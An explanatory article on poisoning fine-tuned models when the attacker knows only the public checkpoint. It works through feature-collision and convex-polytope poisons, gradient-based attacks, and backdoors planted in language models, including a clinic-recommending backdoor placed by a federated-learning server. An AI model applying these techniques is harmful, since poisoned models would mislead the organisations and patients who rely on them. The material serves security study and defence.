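# Data poisoning of fine-tuned models by an attacker who knows the public pre-trained model but not the fine-tuning data

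## The attacker, the victim and what each can see

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training examples to harm the model that learns from them. One version targets a common way of building models, in which an organisation downloads a public model, trains it further on private data and puts the result to use. The attacker can download the same public model, and so knows where this further training starts. The attacker cannot see the private data but has some way of adding examples to it. The American standards institute, NIST (2025), warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that organisations become more exposed as they rely more on ready-made models.

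Suppose several hospitals want software that detects pneumonia in chest scans. No hospital has enough labelled scans, so they pool their scans to adapt a public image model. One contributor is hostile. D is the set of scans from the honest hospitals, which the hostile contributor never sees. P is the set of poisons, the examples that the hostile contributor makes or alters.

### Three ways to adapt a public model

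Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a developer trains a network on a large general dataset such as ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. This produces a checkpoint, a file of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning trains the checkpoint further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. An image network has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a vector of numbers called features, and a head, the last layer or layers, which turns those features into a prediction. InceptionV3, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 features per picture. Its original head predicts ImageNet categories, which don't include pneumonia, so the hospitals fit a new head.

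Training only the new head and leaving the feature extractor unchanged takes the least compute. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, uses "fine-tuning" only for this case. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) calls it "transfer learning". *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) freezes the extractor in every experiment, and uses "fine-tuning" when the head is trained on the pre-training dataset and "transfer learning" when it is trained on a new one. A published result for "fine-tuning" may therefore describe a network in which only the last layer was trained.

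The hospitals can instead train every weight. Training then starts at the checkpoint's weights, θ₀, and changes the extractor along with the head. This takes a lot of computing resources for very large models, so *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation as a substitute. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction, BA, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d by k, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and r = 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. B starts at zero, which makes BA zero too, so training begins exactly at the checkpoint. They worked with language models, but the idea applies to any dense layer, including those in image networks.

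In all three cases the checkpoint settles part of the outcome before anyone contributes a scan, and that makes it worth an attacker's study.

### What the attacker may want

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on test inputs in general. The hostile hospital wants the finished software to misread more scans, regardless of which patients they belong to. An availability attack is an indiscriminate attack strong enough to make the model unusable. Many authors, including Cinà and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably, but the damage can differ greatly. The hospitals may never notice an indiscriminate attack that lowers the software's accuracy from 95% to 90%, but they will stop using the software if it answers at random. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) reserve "availability attack" for attacks that leave a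 model "plainly unusable", and they judge that earlier data poisoning of neural networks had only reduced performance.

A targeted attack changes the model's prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. The hostile hospital might want one particular patient's scan classified as healthy and every other scan classified correctly, so that measuring overall accuracy would not reveal the attack. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and to behave normally without it. NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because someone also has to add the mark to the scan the model is given at test time.

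In any of these cases, the attacker may also be limited in how they can label the data. If radiologists re-read every contributed scan, the hostile hospital cannot label pneumonia as healthy. It has to use clean-label poisoning, which means altering the image so subtly that the correct label still looks right.

The categories were developed for image classifiers and fit text models less well. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of language models trained to follow instructions, considers an attacker who picks certain tasks and makes the model insert a chosen name or sentence into its answers to them. Poisoning can also be used to steal data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), the attacker contributes examples that make it easier to extract the other contributors' training questions from the finished model. This harms privacy but can leave the model's accuracy unchanged.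 In 2022, Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker never touches the model. They choose P, the hospitals train, and the damage appears afterwards. In symbols, for an indiscriminate attack:

$$\max_{P}\; L\big(V;\,\theta^{*}(P)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^{*}(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(D\cup P;\,\theta\big)$$

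On the right-hand side, the hospitals find the weights θ* with the lowest training loss 𝓛 on the honest scans and the poisons together. On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses P so that those weights have the highest loss L on V, a set of clean scans like the ones the software will be used on. Cinà and colleagues write the problem in this form. Lu and colleagues write the head-only version, in which features replace images and θ covers only the head. The problem is hard because the attacker needs weights that do well on D but badly on V, even though both sets of scans come from the same kind of patients.

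For a targeted attack, only the left-hand side changes. The attacker now minimises the loss on the chosen scan, with the false answer treated as correct, plus the ordinary loss on V so that nobody notices. For a backdoor, the attacker uses scans bearing the trigger instead of the chosen scan.

Now suppose that the attacker has a draft of P and wants to improve it. When the training loss is smooth and has a well-behaved minimum, calculus gives the direction:

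$$\frac{dL}{dP}\;=\;-\,\nabla^{2}_{P\theta}\mathcal{L}\;\cdot\;\big(\nabla^{2}_{\theta\theta}\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\cdot\;\nabla_{\theta}L$$

From right to left, the factors measure how the test loss responds to the weights, how far the trained weights shift when something pushes on them, and how an edit to a poison changes that push. Lu and colleagues can use this derivative in one of their attacks because they give their attacker the training data. An attacker who cannot see D cannot compute most of it. Every factor has to be evaluated at the final weights, θ*, which depend on scans the attacker has never seen. The middle factor also sums the curvature of the loss over every private scan, so it would stay unknown even if somebody leaked the finished model. The right-hand factor also needs V, but the attacker's own scans might be an adequate substitute. The left-hand factor depends on D only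 through θ*, because the loss on an honest scan does not change when the attacker edits a poison.

The attacker can compute the features of any picture at the public checkpoint, θ₀. If they also know the new head's initial values, they can compute the gradient of any poison, which gives the direction in which that example would push the weights at the first step.

The formula also assumes an exact minimum, which the hospitals do not really find. When they train only a linear head with a standard loss, the problem is convex, so it has a single valley and the starting point hardly matters. A whole network has many valleys, and people usually stop training before reaching the bottom of one. In that case, θ* depends on the checkpoint, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the order of the examples and when training stops. The attacker knows the checkpoint and probably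 has to guess the rest.

Published attacks either replace the hidden terms or avoid them. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker computes with auxiliary data, a dataset that stands in for D, on the assumption that what hurts the model on one will hurt it on the other. Shafahi and colleagues avoid the training problem altogether. Their objective depends only on how closely a poison resembles one image and how closely its features match those of another, and anyone with the extractor can check both.

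### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs access as well as knowledge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish attackers who add training data, attackers who read and edit the weights, attackers who publish a malicious add-on such as a LoRA module, and attackers who can only upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service. The most common assumption in the work they survey is that the attacker can add training data. *Localize-and-Detect* specifies that such an attacker cannot change the base model's weights, alter the training algorithm or decide the order of the data. The hostile hospital has the same powers and limits, and it adds its data through the shared pool. In other projects, poisoned data may enter through a contractor, a possibility that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison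 Samples* (2025) raises for fine-tuning data.

In the strict case, the attacker has the pre-trained checkpoint and nothing else the victim uses. They still need a way to insert examples into the fine-tuning data, and this usually tells them the task. For example, a request for chest scans marked "pneumonia" or "clear" reveals both the task and the set of labels.

Few studies restrict the attacker's knowledge this much. Shafahi and colleagues come closest, with an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. They justify this assumption by noting that practitioners often reuse the same few networks, such as ResNet and Inception, as feature extractors. Their attacker also needs the image whose prediction is to change and a second image to disguise the poison. Lu and colleagues give the attacker the training data, the model with its pre-trained weights, and the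 training procedure. The attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues does not see the clean examples but reads the model's weights at every step of training and may craft new poisons each time. A hospital that sends in its scans once, before training starts, cannot read those weights or add new poisons during training.

| What the attacker has | Strict case | Shafahi and colleagues | Bouaziz and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
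|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (starting weights) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Later weights | no | no | yes, at every step | can compute them |
| Architecture | yes, with the checkpoint | yes | yes | yes |
| Optimiser | no | not needed | yes | yes |
| Task and label set | usually | yes | yes | yes |
| Auxiliary data | no | two images | yes, from the same distribution | not needed |
| Private data D | no | no | no | yes |

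These attackers can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019), the attacker cannot see the victim's parameters or outputs but can collect a training set similar to the victim's. This attacker knows less about the model than the strict attacker does but has more data. *Winter Soldier* (2025), which concerns the pre-training of language models, assumes the attacker knows the architecture and the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units. The hostile hospital does not fit the strict case exactly either, because it has its own scans as auxiliary data, though its machines and patients may differ from everyone else's. The strict case describes an outsider who can slip images into the pool but has no medical data to practise on.

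If an attack succeeds when the attacker has full knowledge, the result is a rough upper limit on how well the same method would work for an attacker who knows less, but it doesn't show how much weaker the effect would be. Failure is easier to interpret, because a method that achieves little when the attacker has the private fine-tuning data is unlikely to work better without it.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisons, but Lu and colleagues divide the number of poisons by the number of clean examples, while Bouaziz and colleagues divide by the whole batch, poisons included. With 300 poisons and 10,000 clean scans, the two conventions give similar rates, 3% and 2.9%, but with equal numbers of each they give 100% and 50%. The strict attacker may not know the rate, since the size of D can be secret too. They control the number of poisons, and *Poisoning Attacks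 on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* defines its attacker's budget that way.

### A tampered checkpoint is a different attack

All of this assumes that the hospitals downloaded an unaltered checkpoint. An attacker who alters the checkpoint itself does not need to insert any scans. NIST classifies that attack as model poisoning, separate from data poisoning, and it requires different precautions. Checking where the weights came from helps against a tampered checkpoint but not against P.

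Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered the weights of the language model BERT so that certain rare words would flip its classification of a sentence even after a victim had fine-tuned the model on clean data. When they used reviews from other sources in place of the victim's film reviews, these words made the model classify at least 99.8% of negative sentences as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed within one percentage point of the untampered model's.

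That result is dated. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models are much less effective on modern open ones. There are now newer forms of tampering, and fine-tuning does not reliably undo them. *All-in-One* (2026) describes a behaviour planted in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The behaviour was not designed to respond to fine-tuning, but further training on the WikiText dataset activated it within 100 steps, with success rates of 71% and 93% in the two versions tested. Training on the CodeAlpaca dataset left one version dormant and raised the other's success rate to 14% before it fell back to zero.

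## What the checkpoint reveals and what stays unknown

The further the victim's training moves the model from the public checkpoint, the less an attacker gains from calculations made there. If the hospitals freeze the feature extractor, much of what the attacker calculates remains accurate throughout training, but if they train every weight, it becomes inaccurate, sometimes within a single pass through the data.

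### A frozen feature extractor

Let z be the features of a scan, for example the 2,048 numbers that InceptionV3 produces. With a frozen extractor, z is the same on the attacker's computer as on the hospitals', before, during and after training, as long as both sides crop and resize the scans in the same way. However, many image networks contain normalisation layers that keep running averages of their inputs. If the hospitals let those averages update, the features drift even though the weights stay fixed.

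Suppose the new head has one output, with weights w, and predicts pneumonia with probability p = σ(w·z), where σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. For a scan with label y (1 for pneumonia, 0 for clear), the gradient of the standard loss is

$$\nabla_w \ell = (p-y)\,z$$

A training step moves w the opposite way. Because p lies between 0 and 1, a scan always pushes w towards its features if it is labelled "pneumonia" and away from them if it is labelled "clear". So the attacker knows which way each poison pushes w at every training step, whatever the private data are. Only the strength of the push, |p − y|, depends on the current state of the head.

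The same formula gives the effect on another patient's scan. If that scan has features z_t, one step on a poison labelled "pneumonia" changes that scan's score by η(1 − p) z·z_t, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The attacker can compute z·z_t for any two pictures they hold, but not where the honest scans lie among these features. If many honest scans labelled "clear" have features close to z_t, training on them will lower the score as fast as the poison raises it.

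### When every weight moves

Once the extractor trains too, the features themselves change. The attacker can still approximate the fine-tuned network by a straight line drawn from the checkpoint:

$$f(x;\theta)\;\approx\;f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Here f(x; θ) is the network's score for picture x, and ∇f is the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. Once the attacker has chosen a head, they can compute f(x; θ₀) and ∇f(x; θ₀) from the checkpoint. They don't know the displacement θ − θ₀, because it depends on the private data.

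They do know something about their own contribution to it. One plain gradient step on a poison x_p with label y_p changes the score of any other picture x by about

$$-\,\eta\;\ell'\big(f(x_p;\theta_0),y_p\big)\;\;\nabla f(x_p;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$$

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The product of the two gradients does the work that z·z_t did in the frozen case, and measures how much training on one picture spills over to another. As long as the straight line is accurate, the pushes from different examples simply add up. The attacker can estimate that their poisons will raise a patient's score by, say, 0.3, but if the honest scans lower it by 2, the poisons will have achieved nothing.

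The approximation leaves out a term that grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so doubling that distance roughly quadruples the error. Long training makes the approximation inaccurate because many small steps add up to a large distance. A high learning rate moves the weights that far in fewer steps, and it can carry them across a region where the gradient has already changed.

A new random head makes the extractor's gradient hard to predict from the first step. The score is f = w·z, so the gradient that reaches the extractor is a mixture of the gradients of all 2,048 features, weighted by w. If the hospitals draw w at random, the attacker doesn't know the mixture, and reversing the sign of one weight reverses that feature's part in it. The mixture also changes as w changes, and a new head usually changes a lot during training. The attacker can still roughly estimate how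 strongly one picture affects another by averaging over many random heads, because w enters the product of two gradients twice and its random signs partly cancel. But the average may be far from the value for the one head that the hospitals drew.

Low-rank adaptation also introduces randomness, because the matrix A in the correction BA usually starts with random values. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, the first plain gradient step changes the layer by −ηGAᵀA. The attacker can compute G for a poison if they know the head, but they don't know A, which determines which parts of G affect the layer.

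In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 image network, pre-trained on ImageNet, on the small-picture dataset CIFAR-10 and tracked its accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy had fallen by 36 percentage points after one epoch (one pass through the data), by 54 after two and by 55 after sixty. This suggests that most of the network's movement away from its pre-trained weights happened at the very beginning, but the measure is indirect, since modest changes to the weights can ruin accuracy on an old task.

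In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (NeurIPS 2022), Ban and Dong measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of three image networks. The early layers, which respond to edges and textures, changed least, and the later layers changed most. An attacker's calculations are therefore more likely to hold after fine-tuning if they use the checkpoint's early layers rather than its final features.

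### What the attacker still has to guess

The most important thing the attacker doesn't know is the clean gradient, which is the average gradient of the unpoisoned examples. It determines how training would change the network without any poisons, and so how much the poisons have to counteract. Suppose the poisons make up 3% of the whole training set. To cancel the first step completely, their average gradient would have to point in exactly the opposite direction to the clean gradient and be about 32 times as long (0.97 divided by 0.03). An attacker who doesn't know the clean gradient can estimate the required direction and length by running auxiliary data through the checkpoint, as in the gradient-inversion attack of Bouaziz and colleagues.

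The head is a smaller gap in the attacker's knowledge if they know the task. They then know the number of labels and can guess that the head is a single linear layer, but they don't know its starting values. If the hospitals train the head alone before unfreezing the rest of the model, the head's values when full training begins also depend on the private scans.

The order of the examples matters because later training steps can undo the effect of earlier ones. A poison that appears only near the beginning is followed by hundreds of steps on clean scans, while one in the last batch is followed by none. When training makes several passes and shuffles the data each time, every poison appears both early and late, which reduces the role of luck but doesn't remove it.

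Under plain gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a very common alternative, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. Clean examples contribute most of that average. The same poison can therefore move one weight a lot, because clean examples rarely affect it, and barely move another. An attacker who knows that the victim uses Adam still can't compute these steps without the clean gradients.

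### Working with a stand-in model

An attacker can fill all these gaps by building a stand-in. They fine-tune the same checkpoint on auxiliary data, with a guessed head and optimiser, and make poisons that harm the stand-in. The poisons then have to transfer to the victim's model. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a simple measure of how much of an attack's effect is lost in transfer.

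Let g be the derivative of the victim's test loss with respect to a poison, the quantity dL/dP from the previous section, and let ĝ be the same derivative computed on the stand-in. The attacker makes a small edit of size ε in the direction that looks best on the stand-in. To a first approximation, the victim's loss rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}\;=\;\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\,R,\qquad R=\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

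An attacker with full knowledge would do ε‖g‖ of damage, and R is the fraction of that damage an attacker can do using the stand-in. R equals the cosine of the angle between the two derivatives, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. At 60 degrees the attacker does half the damage, at 90 degrees none, and beyond 90 degrees the edit helps the victim. Damage is also proportional to ‖g‖, so a victim whose loss hardly reacts to poisons is hard to harm even with a perfectly aligned stand-in. This approximation is linear in the input, while the earlier one was linear in the weights, and either can fail while the other holds.

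Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten eights and nines. They made poisons with simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, and added up to 125 of them to 500 clean training images, or up to 20% of the whole set. The better the two derivatives agreed, the closer an attack made on a stand-in came to one made with full knowledge. The best stand-ins usually had about as much regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) as the victim. In some pairings, poisons made on the stand-in did even more harm than poisons optimised on the victim itself, probably because the optimisation got stuck less often on the smoother stand-in. Random forests resisted the poisons fairly well, and so did neural networks when the poisons came from simple linear stand-ins.

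These models were small, and none of them started from a pre-trained checkpoint. A shared checkpoint would probably improve alignment, since a stand-in and a victim with the same starting weights and the same head would give any picture the same gradient at the first step. But dL/dP depends on the weights at the end of training, and by then training on different data may have made the two networks' weights diverge. The attacker can't check whether this has happened, because measuring R requires the victim's model.

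### Two tests of an attacker who knows the starting weights

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, directly tested whether the starting weights help an attacker poison data. In semi-supervised learning, the victim has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples and then trains on those predictions. The attacker adds only unlabelled examples, aiming to make the model assign a chosen wrong label to one chosen image.

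Carlini's basic attack inserts a chain of images that blend gradually from a labelled example of the wrong class into the image the attacker wants misclassified. The model learns the labelled example, gives the same label to the next image in the chain, and trains on that guess. This repeats until the target image gets the wrong label. The attacker has to know one of the victim's labelled examples to start the chain.

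An attacker who has the starting weights can begin the chain with the image closest to the chosen one that the starting model already places in the wrong class. This makes the chain much shorter, and the decision boundary has less far to move. With poisons making up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, the attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, and Carlini reports that the chosen image's label changed very quickly.

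Carlini describes this version as more effective than the basic attack, but the success rates alone don't establish that. The basic attack had already succeeded in 7 of 8 trials at the same poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, one of the training methods Carlini tested. The search for a starting image doesn't require any of the victim's training examples, so a more informative comparison is with an attacker who knows none of them. Without the starting weights, such an attacker succeeded against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 in only 3 of 8 trials when poisoning 0.5% of the data and 4 of 8 at 1%. Knowing the weights seems to have made up for not knowing a training example and let the attacker poison less data, though there were few trials and the experiments weren't designed as a matched comparison.

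The starting model also suited the attacker unusually well. Carlini had trained it to convergence on half of the same unlabelled dataset, so it could already perform the victim's task and assign its labels. The hospitals' equivalent would be publishing a working pneumonia detector and then continuing to train it on unlabelled scans from outside. An attacker can't use an ImageNet checkpoint with a new random head to find nearby images that the model already labels "pneumonia", because the model hasn't yet learned to assign that label.

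Ban and Dong's attacker knew less, with no knowledge of the victim's task, dataset or final weights. This attacker altered the pictures that the finished model had to classify, rather than the training data. Using the checkpoint and ImageNet, its pre-training data, the attacker computed a single faint pattern that could be added to any picture. The pattern was designed to make the checkpoint's first layers respond as strongly as possible, on the theory that those layers would change little during fine-tuning.

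Ban and Dong then fine-tuned each checkpoint for ten tasks and added the pattern to the test pictures. The average error rate was 72% for a ResNet-101 (59% with the best older method for that network), 78% for a ResNet-50 (69%) and 95% for a vision transformer (78%). Patterns aimed at the lowest layers worked best after fine-tuning, although those aimed at the middle layers worked best on ImageNet itself.

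Ban and Dong count every error as a success, including errors the model would have made anyway, and they report the best of four stopping points, which a real attacker couldn't have picked without seeing the victim's results. The ResNet-101 average also combines results that range from 11% to 95% across the ten tasks. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a checkpoint's weaknesses can persist after fine-tuning. It is much weaker evidence about poisoning, because a pattern on a test picture acts on whatever fine-tuning leaves of the early layers, whereas a poison has to change training despite the influence of the clean examples.

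### Substitutes for the private data

Auxiliary data can partly make up for not having the fine-tuning data. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely the two must resemble each other by comparing three kinds of auxiliary data in federated fine-tuning, where participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. The attacker is the server, which never sees the participants' text. Just before releasing the finished model, the server trains it once more on 200 examples of its own, 10% of which carry a backdoor. The backdoor is meant to make the model recommend a particular clinic when a user ends a medical question by asking for one.

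They used Llama-3.1-8B with four participants. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers out of ten.

| The server's 200 examples | Backdoor success | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | – | 7.69 |
| Written by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| From the participants' own distribution | 95% | 7.47 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that matching the participants' distribution matters more than the scale of the poisoning. The table gives good evidence that matching matters, since only the matching data planted the backdoor reliably and kept the model's ordinary answers good. But all three datasets were the same size, so the experiment can't show what a larger public dataset would have done. The synthetic data planted the backdoor almost as often as the matching data but failed to preserve the model's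 ordinary answers, and a server that releases an obviously worse model is likely to be noticed.

An attacker who only contributes data may do less of this damage to the model's ordinary answers. The server's examples were the last thing the model trained on, with no other data to preserve those answers. A hostile hospital's examples would be mixed with honest ones that keep training the model on the real task. However, the hospital wouldn't control what the model trains on last. When Zhu and colleagues trained one of their backdoored models further on honest data, with five question-and-answer pairs per step, the backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 42% after 40 steps and to 8% after 100.

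The rest of the paper covers how to obtain matching data without being given any. The server recovers words from the participants' updates and uses a language model to write new questions and answers around them. When Llama-3.1-8B was fully fine-tuned and GPT-4.1 wrote the data, the backdoors succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on four datasets. On the medical dataset in the table, ordinary answers scored 7.41, close to the honest model's 7.69. In a separate test on two datasets, using only 5% of the updates gave success rates of 95% and 100%.

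So the clean gradient, which the strict attacker lacks, can reveal enough about the private data to substitute for them. The attack also worked when the server had only the combined update of all participants. In ordinary federated fine-tuning, each participant receives the new shared model after every round and can subtract the old one to get a similar combined update. This suggests that taking part in such training may reveal much more than the checkpoint does, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test a hostile participant.

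### When pre-training protects the victim

So far the checkpoint has mostly helped the attacker, but Li and colleagues' main experiments show that it can also help the victim. They study unlearnable examples, which are pictures altered by their owner to stop anyone from training a useful model on them. The owner adds noise too faint for people to notice and keeps the correct labels. Although this is meant to protect the data, it is also an indiscriminate attack on anyone who trains on the pictures.

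Most such noise gives the network a shortcut. Every picture of a cat carries a pattern that goes with the label "cat", and a network starting from random weights learns the pattern much more easily than the shape of a cat. It does very well on the altered training pictures but fails on clean test pictures, which lack the patterns. Li and colleagues altered every training picture with each of six existing methods and compared the effects on a network trained from random weights and on one that started from an ImageNet checkpoint. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures. Guessing would score 10%, and the pre-trained network scores 84.1% after training on unaltered data.

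| Method | Random start | ImageNet start | ImageNet start, noise made with a pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4% | 61.8% | 59.8% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2% | 74.5% | 56.1% |
| Linearly separable perturbations | 13.5% | 54.2% | not tested |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.3% | 23.2% | not tested |
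| 14A (made with the pre-trained model CLIP) | 41.3% | 65.7% | – |
| BAIT (Li and colleagues' own method) | 10.2% | – | 14.4% |

All six older methods became less effective, and one lost nearly all its effect. Game unlearnable examples held up best here but did badly on a larger network, a pre-trained ResNet-50, which still reached 71% accuracy.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the features the network already has. A pre-trained network can tell many kinds of object apart before fine-tuning begins, so it can easily connect those features to the labels, and the noise is no longer the quickest way to fit them. Consistent with this, the noise gradually became effective again as they replaced the pre-trained layers one after another with random ones. With error-minimising noise, the weights of a randomly initialised network hardly changed, while those of the pre-trained network changed about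 as much as they did on clean data. The pre-trained network's accuracy on training and test pictures also rose together, so it was evidently learning the pictures.

Knowing the victim's starting weights was not enough when an attack optimised the wrong objective. The last column of the table shows how three older methods, originally designed without the victim's checkpoint, performed when they used it. Robust error-minimising noise improved a good deal, error-minimising noise improved slightly, and transferable unlearnable examples didn't improve. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the pre-trained version of the third method did less damage than the original.

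BAIT, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose, changes the objective. Let δᵢ be the noise for class i. The method looks for noise that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_j;\theta),\,j\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,i\big),\quad i\neq j$$

On the right, a stand-in network is trained as the victim's would be, on cat pictures with cat noise and the label "cat". On the left, the method adds dog noise to a cat picture and adjusts the noise until the network classifies the picture as "dog". The noise therefore has to override the picture's content, whereas older methods only required it to match the label. The published training pictures still carry the noise of their own class and the correct label. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell to 14% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and to 21% on CIFAR-100,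 where clean training gives 56%.

The attacker in these experiments has the whole training set, far more than the strict attacker knows. The attacks depend less on the exact checkpoint. Noise made with an ImageNet network limited a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 to 21% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BAIT also outperformed the older methods when its stand-in started from random weights, which suggests that its success owes more to the new objective than to knowledge of the checkpoint. Some evidence suggests that auxiliary data can replace the training set. Noise developed on CIFAR-10 left a pre-trained network with 25% accuracy on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, compared with 44% to 48% for five older methods. Li and colleagues give no accuracy for clean training in that comparison, so the size of the damage is uncertain.

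The poisoning rate is a more serious obstacle for a hostile hospital than any of this. Li and colleagues altered different shares of the CIFAR-10 training set and compared each result with training on only the remaining clean pictures. With 10% of the pictures altered by BAIT, the pre-trained network scored 83.1%, the same as it did without those pictures. With half altered, it scored 81.1%, slightly better than the 80.0% it reached on the clean half alone. Accuracy was still 71.9% with 90% altered, and fell to 14.4% only when every picture was altered. A small supply of clean pictures was enough for the pre-trained network to learn the task, and unaltered scans would normally make up the large majority of the hospitals' data.

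## Changing one chosen prediction

Li and colleagues had to alter almost every training picture to stop a pre-trained network from learning its task. An attacker who wants the network to misread just one picture needs far fewer poisons, sometimes only one. Suppose the hostile hospital wants the finished software to label a particular patient's pneumonia scan, the target, as "clear". The hospital takes a different scan that really is clear, the base, and alters it slightly to make the poison. Radiologists will still correctly label the poison "clear".

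### One poison beside the target

Shafahi and colleagues make the poison by feature collision, which means giving one picture almost the same features as another. Let φ(x) be the features that the public extractor computes for picture x, and let t be the target and b the base. The attacker looks for the picture

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^{2}+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^{2}$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base's, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms can be small at once because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the features.

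The formula contains only the extractor and two pictures, so the attacker can use it without the training data, as Shafahi and colleagues intended. Their main experiment did use those data to decide when to stop adjusting a poison. They stopped once its features came within 3 units of the target's, a threshold they took from the smallest distance between any two training pictures. An attacker without the data would have to guess a threshold, but this hardly weakens the claim that the attack doesn't need the data.

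A linear head draws a flat boundary through feature space, with "clear" on one side and "pneumonia" on the other. Trained on honest scans alone, it would normally leave the target on the pneumonia side. The poison lies almost on top of the target but has the label "clear", so training moves the boundary until the poison is on the clear side, and the target usually ends up there too. To make this exact, let s(z) = w·z + c be the head's score for "clear", which is positive on the clear side. If the poison has features z_p and the target z_t, then

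$$s(z_t)\;\ge\;s(z_p)-\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert z_p-z_t\rVert$$

If the poison lies closer to the target than to the boundary, the right-hand side is positive and the head must label the target "clear". The private scans affect this result only by influencing whether the head fits the poison and how far the poison lies from the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a frozen InceptionV3 and a new head that classified pictures as dogs or fish. The victim trained the head on 900 pictures of each, plus one poisoned picture. They used each of 1,099 test pictures in turn as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The head's median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, but test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

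This case was easy for the attacker because the head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example, including a poison that lay among examples of the other class. Shafahi and colleagues point out that 100% success isn't generally possible. With 10,000 scans, a head of the same size might be unable to fit them all, and a scan labeled "clear" but surrounded by unpoisoned pneumonia scans would be likely to be misclassified.

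### Several poisons around the target

Feature collision requires an accurate copy of the victim's feature extractor, because two pictures with matching features in one network can have very different features in another. Zhu's convex-polytope attack tolerates more error in that copy by using several poisons whose features surround the target's instead of matching them.

The method rests on a simple property of linear heads. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the features of k poisons, with weights c₁ to c_k that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

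$$s(z_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,s(z_j)$$

The poisons can lie far from the target as long as it falls inside the shape they span, their convex polytope. In that case, if the head gives every poison a positive score for "clear", it gives the target a positive score too. Zhu also proves that if the target lies outside that shape, some linear head will label all the poisons "clear" and the target "pneumonia".

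An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can build m stand-ins, with extractors φ₁ to φ_m, and look for poisons that surround the target in all of them:

$$\min_{p,\,c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert\phi_i(t)-\sum_{j}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j)\big\rVert^{2}}{\lVert\phi_i(t)\rVert^{2}}$$

Each poison must stay close to its own base picture, and the weights may differ between stand-ins. A poison made on a single network can depend on that network's quirks, but poisons that must surround the target in many networks at once have to rely on something those networks share, so they are more likely to surround it in the victim's network too.

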